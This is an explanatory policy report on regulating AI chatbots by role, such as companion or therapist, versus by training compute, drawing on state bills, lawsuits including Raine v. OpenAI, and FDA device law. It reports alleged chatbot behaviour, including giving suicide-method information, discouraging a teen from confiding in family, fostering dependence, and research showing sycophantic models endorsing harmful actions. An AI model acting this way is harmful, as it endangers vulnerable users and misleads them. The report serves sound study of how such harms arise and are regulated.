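# Regulating AI by functional category, such as therapist or companion, versus regulating by capability

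## How a law decides which AI products it covers

Most laws on artificial intelligence cover only some AI products. Some laws cover a product because of the role it plays for its user, such as therapist or companion (a chatbot that keeps up a social or emotional relationship with its user). A class of products defined by such a role is called a functional category. Other laws, called capability-based rules, cover a product because the model inside it is powerful in general, whatever it is used for. Lawmakers usually judge that power by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Capability-based rules mostly target frontier models, the most capable general models of their time.

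Laws that regulate AI by role are multiplying fast in the United States. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey by a Washington policy group, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three more in Congress. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws that governors have signed, eleven of them in 2026. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini make these laws hard to write because they are offered for almost any task. The same assistant acts as a therapist or companion for some users some of the time, and otherwise does tasks such as drafting spreadsheets.

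### Model, product, company, use

A law can apply to the model, the product built on it, the company, or a particular use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed over 80 regulatory and technical documents and found that most of them distinguish poorly between model and product. It defines a model as its trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and the architecture that uses them. A system, roughly what a customer would call the product, adds an interface and everything that configures it, including filters, stored memory, and the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything). The developer, which trains the model, and the operator, which offers a product built on it, are often different companies.

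The distinction between a model and a service built on it can decide who goes to prison. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two people behind AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had used someone else's model, and they argued that it could already write sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court considered what they had added, including altered system prompts, the safety settings and the design of the interaction, and held them responsible. Sun and colleagues reach the same result from their definitions. They also describe a case where the model and the service were not clearly separated. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service, partly because of personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model. The service returned after OpenAI added notices and user controls,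 but OpenAI never made clear whether it had removed the data from the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer to apply frontier rules to the company rather than to individual models. Some of the dangers that worry them don't come from any particular model, such as a foreign government stealing an algorithm or a badly vetted employee sabotaging a safety system. A law that regulates how AI is used can leave the technology almost undefined. In 2025, for example, Illinois and Nevada regulated AI in licensed mental health care without defining "chatbot."

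Wirz, in *AI chatbot regulatory developments*, compares a chatbot to a Russian doll, with these nested layers of law all applying at once.

### Scope tests and duties

Any AI law has two parts that are easy to confuse. The scope test determines which products or companies the law covers, and the duties are what those products or companies must then do. Lawyers also use a wider term, scope of application. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides it into what a law regulates, whom, where and when. The scope test here concerns the what and the whom.

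Utah's 2025 statute on mental health chatbots, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health*, defines which chatbots it covers and then sets duties for their suppliers. It covers a chatbot only if it holds conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, and its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The supplier of a covered chatbot must have it disclose that it is an AI before first use, when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The supplier must also label advertisements and may not sell what users type. Suppliers can be fined up to $2,500 per violation.

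A "reasonable person" test can help decide whether a law applies, as in Utah, or what an operator already covered by the law must do. Under California's companion chatbot law, such an operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025).

Duties vary a great deal even among laws with similar subjects. Of the nineteen kinds of duty in Gluck and Fryc's tracker, Maine's chatbot law imposes one, a notice that the user is not talking to a human, while Georgia's imposes nine. A loose scope test matters more when the duties are heavier. A notice is a small burden on an operator, so a legislature can require it for a broad class of products without much harm if the class turns out too broad. A ban applied to the same class could do far more harm. A law's trigger and its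 duties can also apply to different things. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a statute could use a property of one model as its trigger and then regulate everything risky that the company does.

### Seven kinds of scope test

Legislatures and their advisers have so far come up with seven main tests:

- The maker's stated purpose. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, covers companions whose makers design or market them to simulate a relationship.
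- The product's behaviour. The text published by the New York State Senate covers a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters.
- What the product is able to do. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* covers a chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs".
- What a user would reasonably believe, as in the second half of Utah's test.
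- Training compute. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, started from models whose training took more than 10^26 operations.
- Measured capability. The EU's AI Act reaches general-purpose models that show "high impact capabilities" on benchmarks and other evaluations.
- Company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law on any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

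Size can also mean a product's audience. Bills in Utah and Nebraska make a million monthly users one of their conditions.

A law may combine several tests, and it covers more models if it joins them with "or" than with "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* traces this through the drafts of SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. The second test was meant to include powerful models that stayed below the threshold because of clever training methods. The final version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. The cost test was meant to exclude models that became cheap to train as computing prices fell.

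The tests also differ in when they can be applied. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can generally measure capabilities only once the model exists. It usually becomes clear only after release how a product behaves with a user over several weeks, or what that user comes to believe about it. A stated purpose is easy to check at any time, but the developer can easily change it.

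"Capability" has different meanings in companion laws and frontier laws. In a companion law, "capable of" refers to a product's ability to play a role. A modest model with a warm manner and a good memory may be able to meet someone's social needs. In a frontier law, "capability" means a model's general power across many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about biology. A company could build the most powerful model in the world into a tool that only checks computer code, and that tool would not be a companion. The Future of Privacy Forum calls California's companion definition "capability-based", which fairly describes its wording, but the law contains no test of general power.

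### How far the definitions vary

The chatbot bills vary most in which products they cover. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, sorts the chatbot bills of early 2026 into three groups: those on all chatbots, those on companion chatbots, and those on mental health chatbots. It identifies eleven approaches to defining chatbots, which the table lists from broad to narrow within each group.

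| Group | What puts a product in scope | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All chatbots | Any automated system that simulates conversation | Vermont H 783, Arizona HB 2737 |
| All chatbots | The same, if it uses AI | Maine LD 2162, Nebraska LB 939 |
| All chatbots | Open-ended input and output that no one scripted | Iowa HSB 611, US S 3062 |
| All chatbots | Open to the public, minus a long list of exclusions | Hawaii SB 3001, Nebraska LB 1185 |
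| All chatbots | Human-like replies, likely use by minors, a million monthly users | Utah HB 286, Nebraska LB 1083 |
| Companion | Able to simulate a social relationship | California SB 243, Florida HB 659 |
| Companion | Remembers, asks unprompted questions, sustains personal dialogue | New York S 3008C, Washington HB 2225 |
| Companion | Designed or marketed to simulate a relationship | US S 3062, Oklahoma SB 1521 |
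| Mental health | Any AI used for therapy that requires a licence | Illinois HB 1806, West Virginia HB 4770 |
| Mental health | Designed or modified to give counselling or therapeutic support | Alabama HB 324, Oklahoma HB 4083 |
| Mental health | Talks like a therapist, and users reasonably believe they are getting treatment | Pennsylvania HB 2100, Louisiana SB 5 |

The definitions in the broadest row could cover the scripted menu on a phone company's website, which involves no AI in the modern sense. The Utah and Nebraska bills, among the narrowest in the same group, would exclude any chatbot with fewer than a million monthly users, however intimate its conversations. Small differences in wording also change which products are covered. Most bills on New York's model require the unprompted questions to concern emotions, but those in Virginia and Tennessee do not. Under those bills, an assistant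 that asks without prompting how a job interview went meets one of the conditions.

Some bills appear in more than one row because they define what they cover in two steps. The GUARD Act (US S 3062) first defines a chatbot by its open-ended conversation, then identifies which chatbots are companions by their makers' intent. About half of the year's bills deal specifically with companions.

### How definitions miss

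Any of these definitions can fail by covering too much or too little. In the standard terms, which Schuett gives, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be regulated to serve that purpose.

Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written while SB 243 was still a bill, gives an example of over-inclusion. A hotel's virtual concierge exists to book rooms. If the hotel also gives it a friendly personality and lets it remember returning guests, it may begin to meet their social needs and so might count as a companion. An exclusion for customer service often won't settle whether the law covers such a product. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many bills don't specify whether the exclusion depends on a chatbot's primary purpose,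 and a chatbot on a shop's website will often answer questions unrelated to the shop.

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to generative AI services, but according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), its definitions have so far been too narrow to cover general-purpose assistants. A single test can also be too broad and too narrow at once. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) observe that a compute threshold could include a harmless climate model while excluding a low-compute bot that spreads misinformation.

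Schuett thought that definitions by application, such as facial recognition, could avoid covering too much, though they might still miss risks that come from the underlying technique. He thought definitions by capability were worse because they both covered too much and missed risks. For example, a definition based on the ability to move physical objects would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. He proposed combining elements in one definition. But Schuett wrote before ChatGPT, when most applications came with their own software. It is much less clear that a definition by role stays narrow when one product can take on nearly any role a user gives it.

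Companies also respond to definitions by evading them. Definitional evasion means changing a product's label, claims or features so that it falls outside a definition while people go on using it as before. Wang and colleagues give the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got crops with the traits they wanted, possibly with equal or greater risk. An AI company can rewrite its advertising to avoid a definition based on purpose, or remove a behaviour to avoid a definition that lists behaviours. If a law sets a compute threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep their models just below it.

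Scope creep happens when a rule written for one kind of product also covers others. Ball and Ramakrishnan found it in HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The bill defined a decision so loosely that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Wang and colleagues describe a New Mexico bill that defines AI to include systems that generate content, but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind each output. That requirement makes sense for a credit-scoring program with a known list of inputs, but hardly any sense for a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet.

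### Three invented products

Three imaginary products make it possible to compare one law's scope test with another's.

The coach app is sold as a "wellness" product for anxious people. It runs on a small open model, which anyone may download and build on. Training that model took 10^24 operations.

The assistant is a general chatbot like ChatGPT. It has a memory, so it can bring up in March what a user told it in January. Its model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, thirty times as many as the coach app's.

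The persona app offers a lasting character with a name and a temperament that the user returns to day after day. Its operator did not train its own model and licenses the assistant's model to run the character.

The assistant and the persona app therefore have identical training compute, so a law that treats them differently must base the distinction on the product, the company or the use. The coach app has by far the weakest model of the three, but there is the most obvious reason to be concerned about its users. In practice the three would overlap. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes people growing attached to general-purpose assistants and using companion apps to look up information. Both kinds of product increasingly run on the same software architecture, and the study distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the configuration that serves it.

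## ChatGPT used as a friend and therapist

Most people use ChatGPT for tasks like writing, asking practical questions and looking up facts. Some start confiding in it only after months of such use, but a law on AI companions or therapists has to include or exclude the whole product. The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, describes in detail how his use changed in this way.

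### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed their original *Complaint* in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) describes how his use of ChatGPT changed. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death.

Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and in October he used it to study California's driving rules. Late that autumn he wrote to it that he felt lonely and anxious and had no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. His parents write that it had "transitioned into the role of confidant and therapist." In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. His parents allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes alongside crisis resources,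 and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. He died on April 11, 2025.

The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI launched in May 2024. They object to its memory for personal details, its human-like expressions of empathy, its flattery, its tendency to prolong conversations, and its availability at any hour. New York's definition of a companion also includes memory and sustained personal dialogue.

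They also object to changes in the model's instructions. They allege that in 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care in risky situations". If that is right, the product became riskier through a change of instructions alone, which a scope test based on advertising or training compute would not have detected.

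According to the Raines, OpenAI could see what was happening. Its moderation software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". An operator may therefore be able to detect that its general assistant has become somebody's confidant, though only afterwards, whereas a regulator could not tell this from the product as sold.

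OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back several years, and that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death* quotes the company as also pleading "misuse" and "unintended use". OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, so outsiders can't check the excerpts either side selected. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" because it faulted Adam for using ChatGPT as OpenAI had designed it to work.

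The defense that these uses are unintended is hard to reconcile with some of OpenAI's own conduct. *SB 1119* (2026), a California bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, names ChatGPT as a possible companion chatbot and notes that Altman has promoted its ability to "act like a friend". OpenAI also writes instructions for conversations about suicide, so it expects them to happen. But preparing for an emergency is different from offering treatment.

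In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them until a judge could take over the group. OpenAI had supported the grouping and the Raines had opposed it. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Product makers face strict liability, so an injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

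The newer suits describe roles that companion and therapy laws don't list. In one described by Focal News, a father alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death while acting as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, who had mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes their examples of harm, which include encouragement of suicide and delusions, but also dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Even a well-drafted companion law would address only some of these harms.

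### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI, by contrast, is an app for talking to AI-generated characters. A Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that his mental health had collapsed within a year. Other families also sued. The Assembly Committee lists a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died in 2023 after months of conversations with the characters, and a Texas family who alleged that the app had turned their autistic son against them.

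In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The defendants had also argued that the First Amendment protects what the characters say, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, the Daily Journal reported. Google and the two founders remained defendants, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents families in several of these suits. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

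A functional category fits Character.AI well. The company marketed its characters as companions, so an official could have classified the app on the day it launched. ChatGPT's classification depends on which definition the official uses and which user's conversations they read. Yet the families make much the same claims against both companies: defective design, failure to warn, and features that foster dependency. Courts can apply product liability law to either company without defining "companion." But that law works only after someone has been hurt, and a ruling on one app's design may not settle much about another's.

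### How common this use is

OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured emotional use from their own logs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million consumer conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. It classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% as games and role-play. The sample excluded users who had given an age under 18, so it shows little about teenagers like Adam.

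*How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations and used a privacy-preserving tool to find those in which people sought emotional support, personal advice or company. It found 131,484, or 2.9%. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Claude is for adults only, and many people use it mainly for work.

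Surveys of people give much higher figures than counts of messages. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2026, found that 12% of American teenagers said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because a girl who asks for help with homework fifty times and with a broken friendship once barely changes the share of messages about emotional support, but the survey still includes her in its 12%. The Assembly Committee cites a Minnesota report in which roughly half of teenagers use "companion chatbots" and 11% of all teenagers use them daily, though the result depends heavily on what respondents take a companion to be.

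*Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble. The numbers in the last column are based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations during a week | Share of users | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
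| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The 1.2 million attached users alone would meet the million-user condition in the Utah and Nebraska bills. Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, had roughly 20 million monthly users in 2025. If 2.5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users treated it as a confidant, they would be as numerous as all of Character.AI's users. A law that covered every dedicated companion app but no general assistant could easily miss most of the people it was meant to protect.

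These estimates are rough. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure, and when something is rare, even a small error rate can badly distort the estimate. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would produce about 800,000 false alarms, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic for other reasons.

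### What users get out of it

People who confide in chatbots often report that it helps. A review quoted by the Assembly Committee lists comfort, conversation without judgement, constant availability, and company during illness or grief. It also found that chatbots often supplement users' human relationships, and that users generally know they aren't talking to a person. Anthropic found that people's language became slightly more positive during supportive conversations with Claude. This is weak evidence of benefit, because people who sound more positive at the end of a conversation may not feel better the following week. Trials of purpose-built therapy bots are better evidence, but they tested a different kind of product.

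A broad ban would also take away the benefits. Someone with no therapist who talks to ChatGPT at three in the morning may have no better option. The Raines list the same constant availability as a harmful feature, and it is hard to see how a designer could keep it for one user and remove it for another without knowing a good deal about both.

### Loneliness and flattery

Two sets of experiments help separate the effects of a product's design from those of its users' circumstances. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to use it for personal topics, impersonal tasks or whatever they liked. They then measured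 loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but they also tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. If the companion role itself caused the harm, the people assigned personal conversations should have fared worst on both measures. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage faded at high levels of use.

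Heavy use was a much more consistent warning sign. In every condition, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. People who trusted the chatbot more, or who became attached to others easily, also tended to do worse. But the trial did not assign how much people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. It also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. The trial does count against a rule based only on whether a product is for personal conversation.

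The evidence on flattery bears more directly on how chatbots are designed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) reports that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even in cases that involved deception or harm. In experiments with more than 2,400 participants, some people received flattering answers about a personal conflict and others received less flattering ones. After one exchange, those who were flattered were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

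Because the researchers decided which participants received flattering answers, the difference comes from the answers and not from the participants' temperament. The participants weren't selected for being vulnerable, and the models weren't companion apps. However, the study measured what people intended to do after a brief exchange, which is very different from the months of conversation in the Raine case.

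General capability seems to explain little of this. Flattery arises largely in the later stage of training, when developers adjust a model to give answers that people rate highly, and a small model can learn it as well as a large one. The coach app's weak model could flatter an anxious user constantly. Developers also seem able to change such behaviour without building a more powerful model. In OpenAI's October 2025 figures, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time on an automated test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, against 50% for the previous version. A compute threshold would treat the two versions alike, although the evidence that they differ comes from OpenAI's tests of its own product.

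Capability may still matter indirectly. A model that remembers more and converses better is probably easier to confide in, and people who already rely on an assistant for schoolwork have it open when something goes wrong. Adam's parents say he went from using ChatGPT for schoolwork to confiding in it.

### What companies changed for teenagers

The Assembly Committee lists protections for minors that several companies added after the lawsuits. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, enforced with age checks. OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their children's, turn off memory and chat history, and get an alert if the system detects that a teenager is in acute distress. Meta gave parents summaries of their children's chats and control over which characters the children can talk to, and added daily time limits. Google tightened its content rules for teenagers using Gemini, Snap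 let parents restrict its My AI chatbot, and xAI added a children's mode to Grok, with a PIN to stop children from turning it off.

Most of these measures depend on the user's age and apply whether the child is asking about chemistry or loneliness. Character.AI could bar minors and lose only the use that had caused concern. If OpenAI did the same, it would also take away the homework help that Adam started with. Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic used this policy to negotiate its way out of the California chatbot law named after Adam.

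## Medical device software and the test of intended use

Medical device law is the longest-running attempt to regulate software by what it is for. Congress set up the modern American system in 1976, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs it. A company whose product counts as a medical device generally has to register it, follow rules on manufacturing and labeling, report injuries, and often get the FDA's permission before selling it. Because none of this applies to products that aren't devices, companies have good reason to keep theirs out of the category. Their attempts to do so are a guide to what may happen with AI therapists and companions.

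### How the FDA infers a purpose

The statutory definition of a device, which the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) reproduces, covers any instrument, machine, implant or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. It also covers articles intended to affect the structure or a function of the body. The definition sets no threshold for sophistication, so a wooden tongue depressor is a device, while a model trained with 10^26 operations is one only if somebody intends it for a medical purpose.

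The FDA's regulation 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses*, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. The FDA infers this intent from the company's statements, the product's design, and the circumstances of its distribution, rather than from what the company privately had in mind.

If a company advertises an app that asks people about their mood as a test for depression, the advertisement is enough to show that the app is intended for diagnosis. If the advertisement promises only self-knowledge, but the app compares the answers with the cut-offs that psychiatrists use and reports "moderate depression," the design still points to diagnosis. If the company makes no claims but sells the app mainly to psychiatric clinics, its choice of customers is also evidence of intended use. The FDA added design to the wording of the regulation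 in 2021. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the agency's explanation that it had long treated design as relevant.

A company's knowledge of how people use its product can also show intent, even if the company never advertised that use. However, the regulation says the FDA won't infer a new use of an authorized or exempt device solely from the maker's knowledge that health professionals use it that way. This exception wouldn't obviously help the maker of a general assistant. ChatGPT is not an authorized device, and most people who confide in it are not treating patients. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, so it could hardly claim not to know that people confide in ChatGPT. Under the regulation, such knowledge may show intent but does not necessarily do so, and the FDA does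 not have to act on it.

A disclaimer such as "not medical advice" doesn't settle whether software is a medical device, because it is only one of the company's statements and the FDA weighs it against the other evidence of intended use. Otherwise any company could avoid medical device regulation by adding a disclaimer.

Intended use can also change after the first sale. A seller who intends a different use from the original maker's must label the product for that use. By the same logic, if an operator licensed a general model and sold it as a treatment for panic attacks, the operator would have the medical intent, and the developer normally would not unless it also promoted that use.

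### What Congress took out in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 added section 520(o) to the device statute. The section, published on govinfo, the federal government's document archive, removes five kinds of software function from the definition of a device:

- Running a health care facility, including billing, scheduling and stock control.
- Encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if the function is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.
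- Keeping patient records, if health professionals create or review them, the record system has federal certification, and the software doesn't analyze them for a medical purpose.
- Storing, transferring or displaying test results without interpreting them.
- Supporting a health professional's decisions, subject to several conditions.

Congress left the FDA a way to bring software of the last three kinds back under regulation. The agency must find that a function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish a proposed order, and take comments for at least 30 days. This process does not cover lifestyle software. If a wellness app turned out to be dangerous, the FDA would have to argue that it never qualified for the exclusion, or that it met the criteria for the highest-risk class of device, which section 520(o) keeps under the agency's authority.

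### Decision support for professionals

The exclusion for clinical decision support has four criteria, and software must meet all of them. They appear in the FDA's guidance of January 29, 2026, transcribed in the consultancy Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026):

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
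2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Small differences in input or timing can determine whether the FDA regulates software as a device. Software that analyzes a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device because the stream counts as a pattern, while a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information. The FDA is willing not to regulate some software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider. It would regulate the same software if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry is less able to check the reasoning.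 The agency also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

The third criterion matters most for chatbots. In the FDA's view, software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. A program that suggests treatments for depression to a psychiatrist might therefore escape regulation, while one that gives the same suggestions to the patient would not. This distinction is sensible if the psychiatrist checks the suggestions. But people who confide in a general assistant are using it without a professional, so the exclusion does not cover that use.

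A language model might not meet the fourth criterion even when used in a clinic. The FDA recommends that makers describe the data behind the software, how they validated it, and how its logic applied to the particular patient. A chatbot can easily list reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons may not be what led to it.

The FDA revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced the revision with the current text three weeks later. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the previous version, from 2022, imposed conditions without a basis in the statute. The most important change concerns software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still holds that a single specific directive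 fails the third criterion, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. If it also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will regulate it.

Under this kind of exemption, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to regulate it. The agency can therefore easily grant or withdraw the exemption. It issued the January 6 revisions of both its decision support and its wellness guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

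### The general wellness policy

The FDA defines a general wellness product as one that is intended only for general wellness and presents a low risk. The policy covers both software and physical products such as exercise equipment. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that Section 520(o) already excludes lifestyle software unrelated to disease, whereas a physical product for the same purpose depends on the FDA's discretion.

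The FDA accepts general health claims that mention no disease, such as that a product manages stress, improves sleep or boosts self-esteem. A company may claim that its product improves the flow of *qi*, because being covered by the policy doesn't mean that a product works. The agency also accepts some claims that mention a disease, if experts generally agree that a healthy lifestyle helps with it and the company uses wording such as "may help living well with." For example, an app may track sleep, work and exercise, "which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety." An app that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy, even though the same person could easily be a customer for both apps.

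To count as low risk, a product must not pierce the skin, sit inside the body, or use a technology that may endanger people without specific controls. The FDA's examples of products that don't qualify are sunlamps, implants, skin lasers, electrical brain stimulation and a test that draws blood from a vein. All of these can injure people physically. The wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, but the examples don't help a company judge how risky a conversation is.

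The January 2026 revision mainly concerned wearable sensors. The law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the policy now expressly includes non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or similar measures. For a product to qualify, the company must intend the readings solely for wellness, and must not offer the product as a substitute for an authorized device or use the readings to guide treatment. It must also have validated any readings that look like clinical values.

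The revision also left an ambiguity that matters for mental health apps. In a passage about sensors, the guidance rules out any product whose advertising or interface refers to a specific disease. Read literally, that would exclude the anxiety tracker that the same document approves a page earlier. The FDA probably meant the stricter rule to apply only to products that take measurements, but the text doesn't include that limit.

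### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a wristband that tracks heart rate, sleep and exercise. The FDA treated it as a general wellness product until May 2025, when the company added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, according to The Boston Globe's *Whoop rolled out a tool that measures blood pressure* (2025). The user calibrates the feature once with an ordinary cuff. WHOOP says the feature then estimates the user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep.

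FDA officials spoke with WHOOP twice in May and sent the company a formal warning on July 14. In its *Warning Letter* (2025), the FDA argued that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company claims about it. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices, although their labels mentioned no disease. It also pointed to WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights" on its website, and to the feature's design, which displayed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range.

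WHOOP had disclaimers, but the FDA answered that they could not outweigh what the product did by design, and that some people were using it to monitor their hypertension anyway. The FDA also thought the feature too risky for the wellness policy, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure, who might then go untreated and have a stroke.

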